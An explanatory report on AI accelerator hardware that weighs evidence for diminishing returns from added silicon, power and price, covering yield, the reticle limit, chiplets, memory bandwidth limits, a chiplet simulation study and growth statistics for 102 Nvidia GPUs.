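# Diminishing returns from adding silicon, power and cost to AI accelerators

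## What AI accelerators are and what diminishing returns would mean

An AI accelerator is a chip, or several chips in one package, built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics. Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Companies link thousands of accelerators in data centres to train models and then to run them, which is called inference. Each generation has been faster than the last, partly because the designs improved and partly because the makers used more silicon and electricity in each product, at a higher price. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, and a current chip draws around 1,000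 watts at full load.

A more expensive chip can still be better value. By the same group's count, the 2022 chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the 2016 one. Whether returns are diminishing depends on whether one measures performance per unit of area, per watt or per dollar, and on which operations one counts. Much of the public argument comes from people who make these choices differently.

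### Inside the package

Nearly all the work in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Most of these steps do not depend on each other, so a chip can do many thousands at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) instead uses much of its silicon to control which operations run next, because most software runs short, varied tasks that people want finished promptly. A GPU may take longer over any single instruction (higher latency) but completes far more of them in the same time (higher throughput), according to course notes from the University of Illinois. In slides for a January 2026 talk at Stanford, the computer scientist John Hennessy compared how two designs use their silicon. Control circuits take up 30% of a core in one Intel CPU and 2% of Google's second TPU, while arithmetic circuits take up 21% of the CPU core and 39% of the TPU.

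The arithmetic happens on a compute die, a single piece of silicon. Factories print many dies on a wafer, a disc typically 300 millimetres across, and then cut them apart. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that factories take great care over purity because every defect lowers the yield, the share of usable chips. A single lithography exposure can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres, a maximum called the reticle limit, so some recent packages hold two or more compute dies.

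High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the compute dies, in stacks of memory chips that hold the model's numbers and feed them to the arithmetic units. Epoch AI's overview lists it as the most expensive component. Its performance matters because fetching a number takes far more energy than using it. Hennessy's slides give about 1 picojoule for a 16-bit multiplication and 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a read from off-chip memory. The package also has links to other packages, since large models do not fit on one. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the company's NVLink carries about seven times as much data as the standard connector. In a rack-scale system, such links join a cabinet of accelerators (72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72) so that customers can buy and use it as one machine.

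### Peak FLOP/s and number formats

The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a chip does per second. One multiplication or one addition counts as one FLOP, so a multiply-and-add counts as two. The peak figure on a specification sheet is a product:

peak FLOP/s = number of multiply-add circuits × 2 × clock cycles per second

Nvidia's H100, for example, has 528 matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Each has 512 multiply-add circuits for 16-bit numbers. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so the chip can do about 541,000 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, its peak is roughly 990 trillion FLOP/s.

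An accelerator's peak speed depends on the number format, which fixes how many bits represent each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a die, and each number uses less memory and less memory bandwidth. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the peak. The same H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. These are dense figures, which count every number. Vendors often quote a sparse figure twice as large, which a chip can reach only if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, so that it can skip them.

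A comparison across generations therefore means little unless both chips use the same number format. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticise the popular "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it compares FP16 speeds of older chips with FP4 speeds of newer ones. The resulting rate of progress is nearly double their own estimate. They add that gains from shorter formats cannot continue, because there are few bits left to remove. An alternative, which Epoch AI uses, is to multiply each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the format, so that doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

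Even a fair peak figure is only an upper limit on a chip's speed. The H100's memory delivers about 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so the chip must do about 300 operations for each byte it fetches to reach its 16-bit peak. If a task requires fewer operations per byte, the circuits sit idle while they wait for data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak. To address this problem, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s.

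### Three meanings of diminishing returns

In economics, returns diminish when a producer adds more of one input, holds everything else fixed, and gets less extra output from each further unit. Applied to chips, the output is performance and the input is silicon, power or money. A simple way to separate the amount of an input from the use a designer makes of it appears in *Superscalar Loop Processors* (2026), a paper on processor design:

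performance = area × performance per unit of area

performance = power × performance per watt

If an accelerator's performance and area both double, the whole gain came from using more silicon. Likewise, if its performance and price both double, performance per dollar hasn't improved.

The claim that accelerators show diminishing returns can mean any of three things. Performance per unit of silicon, power or money may still be rising, but by a smaller percentage each year, such as 50%, then 30%, then 15%. It may have stopped rising, so that doubling the computing requires doubling the silicon, power or money. Or it may be rising more slowly than demand, which can happen without any slowdown. If performance per dollar improves by a steady 40% every year while developers want 150% more computing every year, spending keeps growing even though the rate of improvement hasn't fallen.

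In his slides, Hennessy puts the annual growth in demand for computing at fourfold, about twice the growth rate of GPUs, and concludes that developers will need more chips, time, power and money. The "compute crisis" in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) is partly the same gap between supply and demand. Both claims could be true while chips keep improving, so neither is evidence that improvement has stopped.

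A further sense of the phrase concerns models and not hardware. A model's error falls as training compute grows, but ever more slowly. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the usual form,

L(C) ≈ E + K·C^(−κ)

where L is the error, C the compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and K and κ constants. With κ at 0.1, say, halving the part of the error above the floor takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times, the compute. This curve explains why developers want so much more computing. It would look the same if chips were free.

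### An invented example

Suppose a company sells an old accelerator with one die and a new one with two. All the numbers in this example are made up. Peak speed is for dense FP8 calculations, in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| | Old chip | New chip | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 800 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 2.00 |
| Power | 700 W | 1,300 W | 1.86 |
| Peak speed per package | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2.20 |
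| Speed per mm² | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.10 |
| Speed per watt | 1.43 | 1.69 | 1.18 |
| Speed per dollar, if the price goes from $20,000 to $36,000 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 1.22 |
| Speed per dollar, if the price goes from $20,000 to $50,000 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.88 |

The new chip is 2.2 times as fast per package and 10% faster per square millimetre. Per dollar, it is either 22% faster or 12% slower, depending only on the seller's price. If the new chip also supports FP4, its sparse FP4 peak might be 8,800 TFLOP/s, and the seller could compare that with the old chip's 1,000 TFLOP/s and advertise a gain of almost nine times.

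A buyer can always get more silicon by buying more chips, so a useful comparison for the new package is two old ones. Two old chips offer 2,000 TFLOP/s for $40,000. At $36,000, the new chip is clearly the better buy. At $50,000, it needs some other advantage to justify the higher price. For instance, two dies in one package can exchange data faster than two separate packages can, or the new chip may do more work per watt where electricity is scarce.

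The table gives average returns, which are total performance divided by total input. The return on the last addition is the extra performance divided by the extra input. In the example, the second 800 square millimetres added 1,200 TFLOP/s, or 1.5 per square millimetre, which is more than the old chip's average of 1.25. A hypothetical third chip with 2,400 square millimetres and 3,350 TFLOP/s would gain only 1.44 per extra square millimetre, down from 1.5, yet the average would rise from 1.375 to about 1.40. The average rises as long as each addition returns more than the average so far, so it can keep rising for some time after the return on each addition has started to fall.

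The return on added silicon is harder to measure across real generations, because a maker rarely adds silicon without changing anything else. The factory process, circuit design and memory improve at the same time, so the extra 1,200 TFLOP/s above would come partly from those improvements and partly from the added area. Most published comparisons of generations show what buyers got for the larger input, but they cannot show what a larger chip of the same design would have returned.

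### Compute bought and compute wanted

For the industry as a whole, one identity connects chips to budgets:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

The growth terms are multiples, so a doubling of spending and a 1.5-fold gain in price-performance give three times the compute. The identity holds by definition, since price-performance is the compute bought divided by the money spent. Epoch AI calculates it in this way for each quarter, adding up the computing capacity of all the chips sold and dividing by what buyers paid for them. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, the group's figures imply that spending rose 1.56-fold and computing per dollar 1.81-fold, which multiply to 2.8 times as much compute. (The dollars are constant 2025 dollars, and the measure of computing is the one that adjusts for number format.)

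Both factors must cover the same goods. Epoch AI's prices are for accelerators alone, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the total cost. If those costs grow faster than chip prices, computing per dollar of data centre will improve more slowly than computing per dollar of chips. Chip prices also differ from production costs. Nvidia earns a high margin, so the price-performance of its chips could improve without any engineering if competition forced it to charge less.

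Sales record the compute that companies bought, which may be less than they wanted when supply is short. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, yet leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said that they would buy more if they could get it. Demand also depends on price, since a developer would want more computing at $2 an hour than at $4. Sales therefore probably understate demand in a shortage, and a forecast of what future models will "need" may overstate what anyone would pay for.

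### Bigger chips or better systems

Some argue that recent AI chips have grown more than they have improved. Etched, a start-up that designs chips for a single type of AI model, said in its 2024 launch statement that computing per unit of chip area had been "nearly flat for four years". By its comparison, at 16 bits without sparsity, each die in Nvidia's then-new Blackwell generation was only about 25% faster than one in the generation before. Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for work on low-precision formats, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he argues, chips have gained a series of features that designers can add only once, including tensor cores, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers grants that improvements to whole racks still matter, but expects those to run out in 2026 or 2027.

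The opposing view is that whole systems are still improving quickly per watt and per dollar, regardless of gains per square millimetre of silicon. Epoch AI finds that the computing an average dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, even after adjusting for number format. Gains measured on real workloads can exceed those implied by specifications. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Nvidia racks running the same model. The newer rack reached up to 2.31 times the older one's performance per dollar, while chip specifications and hourly costs implied 1.25 times at most. Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

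Many of these claims are compatible. Computing per square millimetre can stay flat while computing per dollar rises, if silicon is a small enough part of the price or if better memory and links keep the circuits busier. The real disagreement is over Dettmers's claim about cost, and it depends largely on whether one-off features count as progress. They do for a buyer deciding this year, but they count in a forecast of the next ten years only if designers keep finding new ones.

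Many of the most vocal companies also have something to sell. Nvidia advertises that its newer racks deliver up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of its Hopper generation, a figure relayed by IT-Online that includes gains from software. Etched needs customers to believe that general-purpose GPUs have stalled, and Etched (2026) has since announced $700 million in new funding at a valuation of $21 billion. Together AI sells computing time, and its *Research POV* (2025) rebuts the hardware pessimists by pointing out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak performance. These interests help explain why one party quotes computing per square millimetre and another quotes throughput per megawatt, though they don't make either figure false.

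## Evidence from physics and manufacturing on larger, hotter chips

A chipmaker can get more speed by running the clock faster or by using more silicon. With either method, each further increase costs more than the last, for reasons engineers understood long before AI chips existed.

### Power and the end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, transistors became smaller, faster and more efficient all at once. The engineer Robert Dennard explained why in a 1974 paper, and the pattern is known as Dennard scaling. It follows from the power that a chip uses to switch its transistors, which is roughly

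power = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they store per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose a factory shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its old size and lowers the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls to 0.7 times its old value and V² to 0.49 times. Smaller transistors switch faster, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 0.48 times its old value, and area per transistor falls to 0.49 times. Each square millimetre now holds twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and draws the same power as before.

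Shrinking transistors stopped keeping power per square millimetre constant in the mid-2000s, because the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even below it. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that this leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold. Its figures imply a tenfold increase for every 80 millivolts or so. The leakage comes from the electrons' thermal energy, which doesn't fall as transistors shrink. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, and they had to stop lowering the supply voltage too, because circuits slow down when it is too close to the threshold. If transistors shrink to 0.7 times their length while voltage and clock speed stay the same, power per transistor falls to 0.7 times its previous value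 but area falls to 0.49 times, so each square millimetre uses about 43% more power.

Faster clocks also increase power disproportionately, because transistors need a higher voltage to switch sooner. If voltage must rise in proportion to frequency, a clock that is 10% faster multiplies power by 1.1² × 1.1 = 1.33. The chip uses a third more power for 10% more speed, so its performance per watt falls by 17%. The penalty also depends on the voltage at which the circuit already runs. In a model of one simple circuit, Horowitz and colleagues found that a small gain in speed took about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

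Power in real accelerators rises less with clock speed than this cube rule suggests. Nvidia announced two versions of its Blackwell chip, the B100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000. xpu.pub's *Nvidia Blackwell GPU Promises 30× Speedup, but Expect 3×* inferred from the specifications that they were the same silicon, with the B200's clock a third faster. The cube rule would put the B200's power at 2.4 times the B100's, but its rated power is only 1.43 times as high. Memory and links use some power regardless of clock speed, and the voltage may not have had to rise by a full third. Even so, the B200 does about 7% less work per watt.

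The power relation also gives designers a reason to build larger chips and run them more slowly. Two copies of a circuit at 80% of the original clock and voltage do 1.6 times the work for 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02 times the power. Extra silicon can therefore save electricity if the work divides into parallel parts, as neural network arithmetic does. But the voltage can't go much lower before it nears the transistors' threshold voltage, so the savings from this method are also limited.

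### Die area, yield and the reticle limit

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies with none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. This makes large dies disproportionately expensive. At 0.093 defects per square centimetre, a die of 430 square millimetres has a yield of 67% and one of 860 has a yield of 45%. The larger die uses twice the silicon and fails more often, so each good one costs about three times as much.

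xpu.pub applied this reasoning to Blackwell, which has two dies close to the maximum size. If each 860 mm² die had a yield of 45%, the site estimated, dividing it into two dies of 440 mm² would raise the yield to 64%. The formula gives nearly the same answer. A yield of 45% on 8.6 square centimetres implies D = 0.093, and at that density a 4.4 cm² die has a yield of 66%. Formulas in which defects cluster together can produce the slightly lower published figure. Ignoring waste at the edges, a 300-millimetre wafer would supply about 37 good large dies or 53 pairs of good small ones, a gain of more than 40%.

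Joseph Byrne, who gave the 45% figure, later pointed out that it was hypothetical. The defect density behind it is plausible, since *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025), a paper on chip layout, uses 0.09 defects per square centimetre for a 7 nm process. But Byrne added that the true yield is probably higher, because a chip like Blackwell is well suited to redundancy. A maker can include spare arithmetic units, switch off the defective ones and still sell the die. If that raised the effective yield of the large die to 90%, splitting it would raise the yield only to about 95%. The simple formula therefore overstates the cost of large accelerator dies, perhaps by a lot.

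The reticle limit is a stricter constraint because redundancy cannot get around it. Lithography scanners project a pattern from a mask onto a standard field of 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The newest scanners, called High-NA, print finer features but cover only half that area, with a field of 26 by 16.5 millimetres, according to *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024). To print a full-sized die with these scanners, a factory must either stitch two exposures together or use larger masks.

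Stitching slows a chip only slightly, but it could greatly reduce a scanner's output. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?* reports that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a 3% drop in clock frequency and a 3% increase in power in the worst case. Engineers at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, cut the performance loss to about 0.2% by keeping most circuits away from the seam. But a lithography consultant told the magazine that the smaller field could reduce a scanner's output by as much as 40%, and each EUV scanner costs almost $400 million. Intel already offers stitching to its customers, according to the scanner manufacturer ASML (2026). ASML also plans to work with the chip manufacturer TSMC on masks large enough to make stitching unnecessary, with production planned for 2033.

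### What splitting a chip costs

Once a design exceeds the reticle limit, its maker must divide it among several dies, often called chiplets. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for estimating the cost of such designs, lists several sources of added cost. Each die needs extra circuits to send and receive signals. The dies usually sit on an interposer, a layer that carries the wires between them, and manufacturing also requires testing the parts and bonding them together. Die-to-die signals can travel only a short distance, so their contacts must sit in a band near the die's edge. If a die needs more contacts than fit in that band, it must be made larger.

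Splitting a die into chiplets can also waste part of each exposure. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, a single die of 25 by 32 millimetres nearly fills the scanner's field. Two chiplets of 13.5 by 32 millimetres are slightly too wide to fit side by side, so each exposure prints only one and leaves half the field unused.

Assembly adds a cost that grows with the value of the package. *NoP Generator* (2026), a method for designing multi-die systems, gives the cost of each bonding step as

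added cost = a + (1/y − 1) × (V + a)

where a is the price of the step, y is the share of attempts that succeed and V is the value of everything already assembled. If 98% succeed, each good package bears an extra cost equal to about 2% of all the parts in it, including dies that were good when they arrived. The success rates multiply, too. If a package had 30 dies and memory stacks, and each attachment worked 99% of the time, only 74% of packages would work.

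TSMC has kept such losses small so far. It now makes packages with 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit, and it says more than 98% of them work, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2026). TSMC (2026) plans a package of 14 times the reticle limit for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. An accelerator can therefore be larger than the reticle limit, which applies only to each die.

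Signals between dies also use more power. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu et al., 2025) compares the energy needed to move one bit through four kinds of connection. The last column below multiplies those figures by the H100's memory traffic of 3.3 trillion bytes per second.

| Connection | Energy per bit (femtojoules) | Power at 3.3 trillion bytes/s |
|---|---|---|
| Within a die | 5 | 0.1 W |
| Between dies bonded face to face | about 600 | 16 W |
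| Through small solder bumps, as with HBM | about 2,000 | 53 W |
| Across a circuit board | about 10,000 | 264 W |

The single-die figure applies to short distances, and crossing a large die takes more. Still, the table shows why makers pay for expensive packaging. A connection between two dies in one package is far worse than a wire inside a die, but several times better than a connection between separate packages.

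### Smaller transistors, in smaller steps

Makers would have less need for larger packages if transistors were still shrinking quickly. *ChipletPart* (2025), a study of how to divide designs into chiplets, uses estimates in which logic circuits became about ten times smaller between the 45 nm and 10 nm processes, while wafers became about 2.6 times as expensive, so the cost of silicon for a given circuit fell by almost three-quarters. By contrast, Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* uses estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28 nm process, and has risen since. The two sets of estimates are hard to reconcile, because most of the shrinking from 45 to 10 nm came after 28 nm. They may include different costs. Design costs, for example, rose 4.6-fold between 45 and 10 nm in the estimates that *ChipletPart*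 uses.

Some of the improvements in TSMC's latest announcements are very small. Its A13 process, due in 2029, will make circuits 6% smaller than A14, due a year earlier. N2U, due in 2028, will be 2% to 3% denser than an earlier version of the same technology and will either run 3% to 4% faster or use 8% to 10% less power. Both are refinements of earlier processes, and gains between full generations are larger, so these percentages understate the overall pace. Still, gains this small leave little room for higher wafer prices, since a 6% reduction in area makes a circuit cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises by less than about 6.4%.

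Accelerators keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory made from the same kind of transistors as the arithmetic circuits. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) reports that SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 7 nm process. Dayo and colleagues attribute this to the way a cell stores a bit, using two circuits that each keep the other in its current state. The transistors in the two circuits must match closely, and random differences between them matter more as the transistors get smaller. Logic circuits tolerate such differences better because each stage restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1.

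A die that contains both SRAM and arithmetic circuits benefits less from a new process than the arithmetic circuits alone do. Suppose SRAM takes up 40% of a die, and a new process halves the area of everything else but leaves the SRAM the same size. The die shrinks to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of its old size, instead of 50%. If the next process does the same, the die shrinks to 55% of its original size, and almost three-quarters of it is SRAM. A designer can leave out some of the SRAM, but the chip must then fetch more data from outside the die, which takes more energy and time.

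### Why arithmetic units sit idle

Engineers describe the limit that memory sets on a chip's speed with the roofline model:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Attainable speed rises in proportion to the number of operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The H100 reaches its 16-bit peak at about 300 operations per byte. With memory bandwidth of 3.3 trillion bytes per second, a task that does 60 operations per byte can reach 60 × 3.3 trillion, or about 200 trillion FLOP/s, which is a fifth of the peak. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the task's speed, but doubling the number of arithmetic units would not increase it.

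Language models fall on both sides of that point. A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces its answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes prefill as limited by computation and decode as limited by memory bandwidth. To produce one token for one user during decode, the chip must read every weight (learned number) that the model uses. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte read. At that ratio, an H100 would reach about 3.3 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak.

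Operators raise this figure by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. By the same arithmetic, an H100 would need a batch of about 300 users to keep its circuits busy. But each conversation also needs its own stored data, the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and may fill the memory before the batch is large enough. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found that decode moves about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill for Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba.

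Making a die larger can worsen this imbalance. Memory and links connect along the die's edges, and Li and colleagues point out in *FengHuang* that when the area grows by a factor of X, the perimeter grows only by √X. A die with four times the area has room for four times the arithmetic but only twice the connections. Designers can partly compensate by sending more data through each connection, and memory makers keep raising the speed of HBM, but bandwidth has grown more slowly than peak FLOP/s. *FengHuang* is a Microsoft Research proposal for a different memory system, so Li and colleagues have a reason to emphasise the problem, but the geometry is easy to check.

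Wiring inside the die can grow faster than the number of processors. A crossbar is a grid of switches that lets any processor on a chip reach any part of its shared memory. Doubling both the processors and the memory banks requires about four times as many switches. Chipmakers avoid some of this growth by grouping processors and giving each group its own smaller network, but communication between groups is then slower.

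### A simulation of multi-chip GPUs

In October 2026, Ibáñez Bolado, Pérez Pavón and colleagues at the University of Cantabria in Spain tested how these limits combine. In *Divide and conquer*, they simulated GPUs with 128 to 1,024 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated blocks that do a GPU's computing. They divided the SMs among 4, 16 or 64 chiplets, which they connected in several ways. The simplest was a ring, in which each chiplet links to two neighbours. In a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up, each chiplet has four links. In the most densely connected design, every chiplet had a direct link to all the others in its row and column. They ran seven general benchmarks, including matrix multiplication, graph searches and Fourier transforms. Each benchmark did the same amount of work on every design.

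With four chiplets in a ring, eight times as many SMs made the programs only 1.23 times as fast on average. For most of the programs, 128 SMs already saturated the ring, so the additional ones mostly waited. Dividing the SMs among more chiplets lowered performance as long as the chiplets stayed in a ring. With 512 SMs, going from four chiplets to 64 cut performance to 0.59 times its previous level, because messages took about 16 times as long to arrive.

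A better network reversed the result. Sixteen chiplets connected in a torus, with 256 SMs in total, ran 2.40 times as fast as a four-chiplet design with the same number of SMs and used 4.45 times less energy. (One passage in the paper gives the speedup as 2.58.) Much of the energy saving came from using smaller crossbars inside the chiplets, since crossbars dominated energy use once a chiplet had more than about 32 SMs. If a crossbar's wiring grows with the square of the number of SMs, 16 chiplets with 16 SMs each need a quarter as much wiring in total as four chiplets with 64 each.

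The two designs differed in their memory controllers as well as their networks. Each chiplet had its own controller, so the 16-chiplet design had four times as many as the other. When the researchers quadrupled the memory controllers in a different design, with 1,024 SMs on 16 chiplets, performance rose by only 11%. That suggests memory controllers alone don't explain the difference in performance, although the result might differ with 256 SMs.

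The energy figures are more doubtful. In the simulation, a GPU on a single die used between 5 and 253 times as much energy as the chiplet designs. But an H100 has 132 SMs on one die, about four times the number at which the simulated crossbars became dominant, and it runs at 700 watts, so its wiring evidently uses less energy than the simulated wiring. The study also included no language models, and it kept the size of each task fixed, so it couldn't show what happens when developers use a larger chip to run a larger model. It is good evidence that extra units can be nearly useless without better connections, but the exact ratios probably don't apply to commercial accelerators.

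### The forecast of a GPU plateau

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicted that GPUs built from today's kind of transistor would reach physical limits and stop improving in performance between 2027 and 2035. The forecast used a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs released up to 2021. Two variables, the size of the transistors and the number of cores, explained almost all the progress since 2006, and the researchers extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a single silicon atom, and a core could not work with far fewer transistors than the leanest past cores. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. GPU performance would level off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

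That number refers to 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU's ordinary circuits and excludes tensor cores, which perform most AI computation. The H100's 990 trillion FLOP/s is already at the top of the predicted range, but it doesn't refute the forecast because it comes from tensor cores working on 16-bit numbers. The model also left out three-dimensional chips and did not explicitly account for heat. It did not treat die size as a separate variable, partly because the researchers expected larger GPUs to improve performance but not necessarily price-performance.

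Developments since then support part of the forecast. TSMC's plans for 2028 and 2029 include the small steps described above, as one would expect if transistors are approaching a limit. But the predicted period hasn't begun, and TSMC is still scheduling new processes for 2029, so it's too early to say whether the dates were right. Meanwhile, accelerators have improved largely in ways that the model excluded or did not separate out. Makers now put several dies in a package, and TSMC expects to stack dies made with its A14 process from 2029. Tensor cores and shorter number formats have raised the speeds that matter for AI without smaller transistors. The quantity that Epoch AI forecast could therefore plateau on time with little effect on AI developers for some years.

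Physical arguments are most reliable for predicting the direction of an effect. With a given manufacturing process, a faster clock uses more energy per operation, a larger die costs more per working square millimetre, and extra arithmetic capacity is less useful if memory and links don't keep up. Physical arguments also imply a limit to improvement, but estimates of that limit differ widely. According to a 2021 analysis that Epoch AI cites, engineers could still increase transistor density by 20 to 100 times, depending on whether they could stack transistors cheaply.

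Such arguments are a poor guide to the pace of improvement below the ceiling, because that depends on what designers invent. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly quadruples peak speed, but the physics of transistors can't be used to predict when developers will learn to train or run models that way. Constantin considered a scenario in which memory bandwidth kept growing at its historical rate and training runs could not get much longer. The compute used to train the largest models could then grow no more than threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 would arrive around 2040. OpenAI released a model with that name in 2025, though the name doesn't establish how much compute was used to train it. The scenario also assumed that nobody would find a way to need less bandwidth, although the essay described software that had already tripled one model's training speed by reading memory less often.

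## Statistical studies of chip specifications since 2006

Researchers have estimated how fast chips have improved by fitting growth curves to data from specification sheets. The most detailed study of AI chips, Del Sozzo et al. (2026), covers 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs, from its 2006 design, the company's first for general computing, to the B300 of 2025.

### Growth rates for 102 Nvidia GPUs

For each measure, such as speed or price, the researchers fitted a single exponential curve to the whole period:

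Y = α × e^(βt)

Here Y is the measure, t is the year, and α and β are constants that the regression estimates. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. If β is 0.523, for example, the measure grows by 68.7% a year and doubles every 1.32 years.

They fitted these curves to all 102 GPUs and separately to 18 top chips, roughly one per year. They chose the top chips by average peak speed across 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, considering only GPUs with a published price. In the table, speeds are dense FP16 peaks, prices are launch prices not adjusted for inflation, and power is thermal design power.

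| Growth per year | Top chip of each year | All 102 chips |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Memory capacity | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Rated power | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55.4% | about 55% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | about 37.5% | 40.8% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 7.8% |

The per-dollar rate for top chips is their speed rate divided by their price rate (1.687 ÷ 1.227 = 1.375). The doubling times in the study's abstract (1.43 years for FP16 speed, about 5 for price and 15 for power) are for all 102 chips, and speed, price and power rose faster among the top chips. One reason for the difference is that a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts.

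A rate of 68.7% is very high by historical standards. Del Sozzo et al. note that it is only a little below the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

### Price rose faster than power

In the 1.32 years it took the top chip's FP16 speed to double, its price rose by about 31% and its rated power by about 12%. Averaged over the whole period, buyers therefore got far more computing per dollar and per watt, even though the chips cost more and used more electricity.

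Over ten years, the fitted trends imply an 82-fold gain in FP16 speed per watt but only a 24-fold gain per dollar. If electricity prices stayed the same, the electricity needed for a given computation would have become cheaper much faster than the hardware. Del Sozzo et al. take this as a sign that hardware purchases increasingly dominate the lifetime cost of computing, though they say this needs confirmation.

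The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia usually doesn't publish an official price for its most powerful chips, and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers found prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. The study also doesn't adjust for inflation, which makes progress per dollar look slower. If overall prices rose by 2.5% a year, the top chips' gain per dollar would be about 41% a year in constant dollars, instead of 37.5%.

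Nvidia calculates peak speed at the boost clock, which a chip can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its rated power and has to slow down. Dividing peak speed by rated power therefore overstates how much work a chip can do per watt over a long run. Growth rates are less affected, as long as the overstatement is similar for every generation.

### Computing outran memory

The top chips' memory bandwidth grew less than half as fast as their FP16 speed, so the number of operations they could do per byte fetched grew by 30.2% a year. The Tesla C870 of 2007, the oldest top chip in the study, could do about 4.6 operations per byte, while the H100 can do about 300. A workload that does 60 operations per byte, as in the earlier roofline example, can reach only a fifth of the H100's peak speed but could have reached the C870's full peak.

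High-bandwidth memory (HBM) kept the gap from growing faster. Nvidia adopted it in 2016, and the first GPUs with it had more than twice the bandwidth of the best previous model. Bandwidth has since grown by 26.8% a year on GPUs with HBM, about twice the rate for GPUs with ordinary graphics memory. But HBM is expensive, so bandwidth per dollar improved by only 5.6% a year on the top chips and took about 13 years to double.

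That slow rate matters most for tasks limited by memory, such as the decode phase of inference. An operator who bought a new top chip for this work would have gained much less per dollar than the FP16 figures suggest, although shorter number formats make up some of the difference.

Epoch AI found a similar gap in its 2023 study of a different set of chips. Memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years.

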